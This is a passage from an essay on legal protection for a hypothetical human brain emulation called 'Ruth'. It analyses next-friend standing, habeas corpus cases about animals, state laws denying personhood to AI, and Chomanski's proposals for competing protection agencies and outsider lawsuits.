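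If Congress treated the emulation as the laboratory's ward and applied the children's rule, the laboratory would be both researcher and guardian, so the advocate could have no ties to it. But the laboratory could argue that its modification needs no advocate because it directly benefits the emulation by relieving distress. Columbia made the same argument about its trials, and federal officials never tested it. The duty to appoint an advocate should instead begin with an event that nobody has to classify as beneficial or not, such as the first time the laboratory runs an emulation.

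A public registrar could choose the advocate and record the advocate's name for each copy of the emulation. Regulators could then count the copies without an advocate in minutes, whereas New York had to search old files. The registrar would also have to check each advocate for outside ties, since the ban on them did not prevent at least six improper appointments. Members of the board that approved the research should not be eligible to serve as advocates.

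Strictly enforcing the requirement for an advocate in the HIV trials could have harmed the children, because a child kept out for lack of an advocate might have missed a drug she needed. Waiting does much less harm to an emulation. The law could therefore forbid the laboratory to run a copy before its advocate has accepted the appointment, as with a guardian. A dishonest laboratory might run an unregistered copy, but this would take so much computing that inspectors could probably detect it by comparing the laboratory's electricity use with its declared runs. The registrar should also have a deadline for the appointment, so that the emulation is not left paused indefinitely.

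Congress would have to give the advocate a legal right of access to the emulation and its records. Otherwise the laboratory could refuse by citing Ruth's privacy, much as New York State cited confidentiality laws when it kept the children's medical records from investigators. The advocate should also remain in place for as long as any running or stored copy of the emulation exists. Under the American rule, an advocate's duty ends when the child leaves the study, but a child can go on living without the researchers. The laboratory would have little reason to keep Ruth's emulation once it had finished with it.

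## Lawsuits by outsiders, from Naruto and Happy to Chomanski's proposal for emulations

A registrar who appoints an advocate for every copy can protect only the copies that a laboratory declares, and an appointed advocate may be overworked or too friendly with the laboratory. In either case, somebody else would have to sue for the copy. American lawyers call a person who sues for someone unable to do so a "next friend", and American courts are wary of people who volunteer for the role.

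### What a next friend must prove

The leading case concerned Ronald Simmons, who killed 16 people in Arkansas in 1987. After each of his two death sentences, he told the trial court to let the sentence stand without an appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, asked to appeal as Simmons's next friend. Whitmore wanted the appeal for his own benefit, because Arkansas compared death sentences with one another and he wanted Simmons's crimes included in any future comparison with his own.

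The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Whitmore in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). It held that a next friend must explain why the person cannot sue for himself, for example because of mental incapacity or lack of access to a court, and must be "truly dedicated" to that person's best interests. The next friend has to prove both, so that "intruders or uninvited meddlers" cannot take over other people's cases. The Court noted that some lower courts had also required "some significant relationship" between the two, but it did not decide whether this was essential. Whitmore failed because the Arkansas courts had found Simmons competent to give up his appeal.

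Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent joined by one colleague, pointed out that the Arkansas Supreme Court had reversed 8 of the 19 death-penalty cases it had reviewed since 1983. Serious errors were common, but the ruling meant that no appeal court would look for one in Simmons's case.

An outsider could easily show that Ruth's emulation is unable to sue. Proving a relationship with the emulation would be harder, because the people who know it best may be its makers, or relatives with interests of their own. Foster children in Rhode Island faced a similar difficulty when they challenged the state's child welfare system. The state's Child Advocate, an official who monitors that system, told the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, that people close to the children had possible conflicts of interest or had declined to take part, so she proposed outsiders. According to *Sam M. Ex Rel.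 Elliott v. Carcieri*, the defendants objected that guardians ad litem already represented the children in the family court. The appeals court let the outsiders proceed in 2010. An emulation's next friend could cite that decision if the official guardian was doing nothing, but would first have to persuade the court that an emulation can have a next friend.

### Why PETA could not speak for Naruto

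In 2011 a crested macaque called Naruto allegedly photographed himself with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended in an Indonesian reserve. Slater published the pictures. In 2015 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and the primatologist Antje Engelhardt sued him for copyright infringement as Naruto's next friends. Engelhardt had known Naruto since his birth, but she withdrew during the appeal, leaving PETA as his only next friend.

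In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated a significant relationship as a firm requirement for a next friend. PETA could not act as Naruto's next friend because it had claimed no closer relationship with him than with any other animal. The judges added that even someone close to Naruto could not have qualified. Congress has authorised next friends for prisoners and for a "minor or incompetent person", but not for animals, and the judges would not extend the list.

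The judges also doubted that PETA was a good friend to Naruto. After the oral argument went badly, PETA announced a settlement in which Slater would give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting macaques' habitat. PETA and Slater then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the lower court's ruling. Naruto was not a party to the settlement, which did not resolve his claims. The judges suspected PETA of trying to avoid an unfavourable precedent and wrote that it seemed to use Naruto as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". PETA disputed these criticisms at length, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *En Banc Review Requested in “Monkey Selfie” Copyright Case*.

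PETA's failure did not end the case. Under the federal rules, a court must consider whether an incompetent party is adequately protected, and it may appoint a guardian ad litem or a lawyer if nobody suitable has come forward. The majority thought competent lawyers had protected Naruto's interests well enough for the court to decide his claim. The judges also had to follow the court's earlier decision, in a case about whales and dolphins, that an animal can satisfy the Constitution's requirements for bringing a case, although they thought that decision was wrong. Naruto lost because the Copyright Act does not expressly allow animals to sue.

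Judge N. R. Smith agreed that the court had to dismiss the case, but he objected that the majority's reasoning would let any self-appointed lawyer sue for "anyone or anything" without permission. The majority's reasoning could help Ruth's emulation, though. If a court accepted that the emulation was a person, it could let a case continue while replacing a next friend who turned out to have the wrong motives. A judge should also have to approve any settlement, to stop a campaign group from trading the emulation's claims for something the group wants.

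### Happy and the limits of habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a court order that makes whoever is holding a person justify the detention. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that seeks legal rights for some animals, sought this order for Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about four decades. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile. The group argued that Happy was so intelligent and autonomous that confining her was unlawful, and asked the court to move her to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo was breaking any law on elephant care.

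By five votes to two, the New York Court of Appeals, in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* (2022), refused. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore gave several reasons:

- Habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence is beside the point.
- In New York the order normally leads to immediate release, but Happy could only go from one enclosure to another.
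- Legal persons can usually bear duties as well as rights, and animals cannot, either individually or as a group.
- If Happy won, courts would face petitions about farm animals, pets and laboratory animals, with no clear rule about who could bring them.

Both dissenters thought the majority had viewed the history of habeas corpus too narrowly. According to National Geographic, Judge Rowan Wilson noted that people had used it to challenge slavery. The National Sea Grant Law Center quotes him as saying that whether an elephant is a "person" is "not relevant" to whether habeas corpus can be used to challenge a confinement. He would have weighed the value of confining Happy against the value of releasing her. Judge Jenny Rivera argued that captivity denied Happy the life of an autonomous elephant and was unjust in itself. DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people "odious" and said that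 neither dissenter had offered a workable standard.

The majority's argument about duties would be weaker against an emulation. A healthy emulation could keep promises and pay taxes, so an impaired one would, like a human infant, belong to a group whose members can usually bear duties. The rule about release would be a bigger obstacle, because Ruth's emulation could not run without a computer. Its next friend would have to ask for a transfer to another host, much as the group wanted Happy transferred.

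In 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elderly African elephants. The state's habeas statute covers "any person", which the judges read to mean human beings. They added that the legislature would have said so if it had wanted such a large change. The trial court had also refused to recognise the group as next friend, because the group had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. A laboratory would surely make the same claim about an emulation it had built and watched every day. Later in 2025, Michigan's Court of Appeals ruled against the same group in a case about seven chimpanzees.

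Courts elsewhere have been more willing to grant habeas corpus to animals. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted it to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo, and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. That ruling does not bind American courts, but it undermines the idea that habeas corpus cannot work when an animal has to move from one form of captivity to another.

### Statutes that deny personhood to AI

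An emulation may face a legal barrier that Happy did not. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence.

Neither legislature was thinking about copies of human brains. Ruth's next friend could argue that the emulation's intelligence is not artificial, because engineers copied it from a woman instead of designing it. A judge would more likely say that a mind running as software on a company's computer is what the legislators meant. The statutes' choice of verb might matter more. If the emulation is Ruth, she was already a person before the scan, so a judge in Idaho could claim to be recognising her personhood rather than granting it. Utah's wording rules out that argument.

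An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would leave even less room for such lawsuits. It would declare all AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property. Its definition of AI includes software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, which describes an emulation fairly well. Legislators in Missouri and Oklahoma have also proposed to rule out personhood for AI. These bills sensibly aim to stop companies from blaming their machines for harm, but a declaration that no software can feel would also prevent a court from hearing evidence that a particular emulation is in pain.

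These laws would probably stop a court from appointing an ordinary guardian, because guardianship statutes apply to persons. But a legislature could still create a representative for emulations without making them persons. Most American states already let people leave money in trust for a pet, and a court can name somebody to enforce the trust. Since 2016, Connecticut has let judges appoint an advocate in cruelty cases involving cats and dogs. The advocate formally represents the interests of justice, not the animal, but can investigate and make recommendations. Without a similar law for emulations, even a sympathetic judge would have very little legal basis for appointing a representative.

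### Chomanski on why emulations are vulnerable

The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski doubts that any official body can be trusted to protect emulations. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), he starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. An emulation that could get computing from ten independent hosts would be less vulnerable than one that depended on a single laboratory, and less vulnerable still if the hosts could refuse only for good reasons.

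Adults who board a plane or fall in love choose to depend on others, and rarely for everything they need. An emulation depends on others for its whole existence without having agreed to it. Chomanski compares it to a very small child who may never outgrow this dependence, even if it has an adult's mind.

Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask whether it is wrong to create such a being. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects for a man called Balthasar, but will also implant a device that lets him change the child's personality or kill it at any time. Accepting would be permissible if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but monstrous if people enjoyed cruelty. Real people are mostly self-interested, so Chomanski concludes that whether Balthasar may accept depends on what stops him from abusing his power. The officials who supervise him are self-interested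 too, and Chomanski tests several familiar safeguards against that problem.

Licensing the makers of emulations would resemble proposals to license parents. Chomanski expects companies and interest groups to capture the licensing body, especially if emulations bring money or prestige. He also doubts the model of child protection services, which investigate after a complaint. He cites research that found mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, along with anecdotal reports of abuse of power. The research deserves more weight than the anecdotes, though investigators could have rescued some children even if the average effect was zero.

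Chomanski discusses review boards in reply to the philosopher John Basl, who worries that researchers will neglect artificial minds if nobody oversees their work. Chomanski cites Todd Zywicki, a critic who thinks review boards have a poor record of achieving their aims. Three other papers he cites stress that researchers lack workable ways to measure whether boards protect anybody. This evidence gives reason to doubt that boards work, but it doesn't show that they fail. The gaps in Columbia's records of the HIV trials are more specific evidence against boards. But that case also shows why it matters what would replace a bad board, since investigators could identify decisions as missing only because federal rules required them.

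Chomanski also considers letting citizens contest official decisions about emulations, as republican political philosophers recommend. He doubts that voters would bother, since most know little even about policies that affect them.

### Should an emulation own its hardware?

In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg proposed that emulated persons should have strict privacy protection and should either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection over it, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies". Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help enforce this. Under the proposal, the laboratory could no longer use its simplest argument, that it may do as it likes with its own computer.

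Chomanski replies that the people who write and enforce these protections would be no more trustworthy than the people who make emulations. If we could count on officials to put an emulation's welfare before their own interests, he argues, we could count on the makers to do the same.

This reply seems too strong. Judges and police officers are imperfect, but most people's homes are still fairly safe from their neighbours, partly because a thief would need several officials to cooperate. Encryption also keeps working after the people who installed it lose interest. Chomanski's own preferred scheme needs courts to enforce contracts, so he has to trust officials to some extent.

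Ownership has a different weakness for an emulation that lacks capacity, because a guardian would still have to use the property on its behalf. Ruth's emulation could not decide whom to admit to its machine, and whoever held the encryption key would have the power the laboratory has now. If the guardian could not pay for electricity, owning the machine would not keep the emulation running.

### Competing protection agencies

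Chomanski would prefer a market in which agencies compete to protect emulations. He assumes that humanlike emulations could work and earn money, and that they would spend some of it on protection. An emulation that disliked its agency could move to another, so rival agencies would have a reason to look for badly treated emulations and offer them something better. Agencies might discover secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their taxes.

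The ability to leave is a safeguard that most of the guardians and boards considered so far do not offer. But an emulation could use it only if it could contact other agencies without its host's permission and another host had room. If running one emulation takes something like a data centre, there may be only a few hosts, and they might all offer similar terms.

Chomanski concedes that the market fails completely for emulations of animals such as cats and dogs, which could not communicate their choices, sign agreements or apply for citizenship. He does not discuss human emulations too impaired to do these things, but his reasoning applies equally to them. Ruth's emulation has no income and would forget an agency's offer before hearing all of it. An agency could neglect her without losing her to a competitor.

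In a footnote he suggests that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire an agency before their brains are scanned. Ruth might have done this. Perhaps the contract could work even if the emulation is someone new, since people often pay for services for someone else. But she would have needed to name a person who could dismiss the agency after her death. That person would be a proxy, which raises the usual questions about who should appoint and supervise one.

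### Outsiders who sue for a share of the damages

Chomanski suggests that the law could let outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal-like emulations and keep part of any damages. The threat of a lawsuit would discourage abuse, and the reward would encourage people to look for it, whether they were compassionate or only wanted the money. An emulation would not have to ask for help, as BINA48 did by emailing lawyers in Rothblatt's mock trial.

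A well-established parallel in American law is the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue someone who has defrauded the federal government and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The claim belongs to the government, which suggests a way around the laws on AI personhood. A state could fine laboratories for mistreating emulations, let an outsider sue for the fine in the state's name, and spend most of it on the emulation's care. Nobody would have to prove that the emulation was a person or that the outsider was its friend.

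The reward determines which cases people bring. Suppose an outsider would keep a quarter of a $500,000 award and has a 40% chance of winning. Her expected reward is 0.25 × 0.4 × $500,000, or $50,000. If she must pay an independent modeller $80,000 to analyse the emulation's records, she will not sue unless she has a motive besides money. Doubling her share would make the case worthwhile but leave only half the award for the emulation. If she lost, she might also have to pay the other side's legal fees. The Ninth Circuit awarded Slater's side its fees for the appeal.

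Chomanski acknowledges "something of a perverse incentive", because people who hoped to sue would profit when emulations suffered. A technician who noticed a painful setting might wait to report it until the damages had grown. The makers of emulations would have a motive to conceal abuse.

He suggests that the makers' liability insurers could limit these temptations. To avoid paying claims, an insurer might inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more, as insurers do with buildings that lack sprinklers. Inspections could catch problems before anyone sued. But an insurer loses money only on mistreatment that somebody can prove. An emulation that could not express distress, in a laboratory that kept few records, might seem very unlikely to lead to a claim. The law would therefore have to require complete records and treat missing ones as evidence against the laboratory.

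Chomanski calls his solutions schematic. He also worries that governments might compete to attract research by narrowing their definitions of abuse, and says he is not sure how to prevent it.

### Who could sue for Ruth's emulation

Suppose the laboratory carries out its modification without asking anybody. The emulation becomes calm but no longer recognises the husband's voice. The husband would probably notice at his next visit, if the laboratory allowed one. Ruth's brother, who does not visit, might never find out. The technicians would know at once, but they could lose their jobs by speaking up, and confidentiality agreements might forbid it.

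Secret detention raises a similar problem. In 2017 American forces held a US citizen in Iraq without releasing his name, so no relative knew to sue for him. Harman-Heath (2020) argues that the government should have to identify a potential next friend for such a prisoner and notify that person. A laboratory could have the same duty. Before first running an emulation, it would register two people outside the company, and it would tell both about every modification and every sharp rise in distress. Employees who reported a breach would need legal protection.

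If a court accepted the emulation as a person, the husband could most easily show a significant relationship. The brother could point to his relationship with Ruth, though he has hardly any with the emulation. Each could question whether the other is truly dedicated to the emulation's best interests. A technician who had looked after the emulation for months might have a better claim than either. A charity that had never met it would probably fail as PETA did, unless a legislature let outsiders sue, as Chomanski proposes.

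None of them could do much in Idaho or Utah under the present statutes. The husband might still sue for breach of contract if the laboratory had promised him visits, but he would be enforcing his own rights, so a court could compensate him for the lost visits without changing the emulation's situation.

Damages would do little for the emulation except pay for its upkeep. It would need a court order requiring the laboratory to preserve the copy saved before the change, hand over its records and make no further changes. Pausing the altered emulation would be safest until a judge had heard from an independent modeller. If the laboratory could no longer be trusted, the judge could order it to transfer both versions to another host.

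Such an order would earn Chomanski's outsider nothing, because there would be no damages to share. She would earn more by waiting until the harm was large and then suing for damages. A legislature could correct this by making the laboratory pay a fixed fee, plus legal costs, to whoever first obtained a justified order to stop the mistreatment. The fee should be the same however long the emulation had suffered, so that nobody would gain by waiting.
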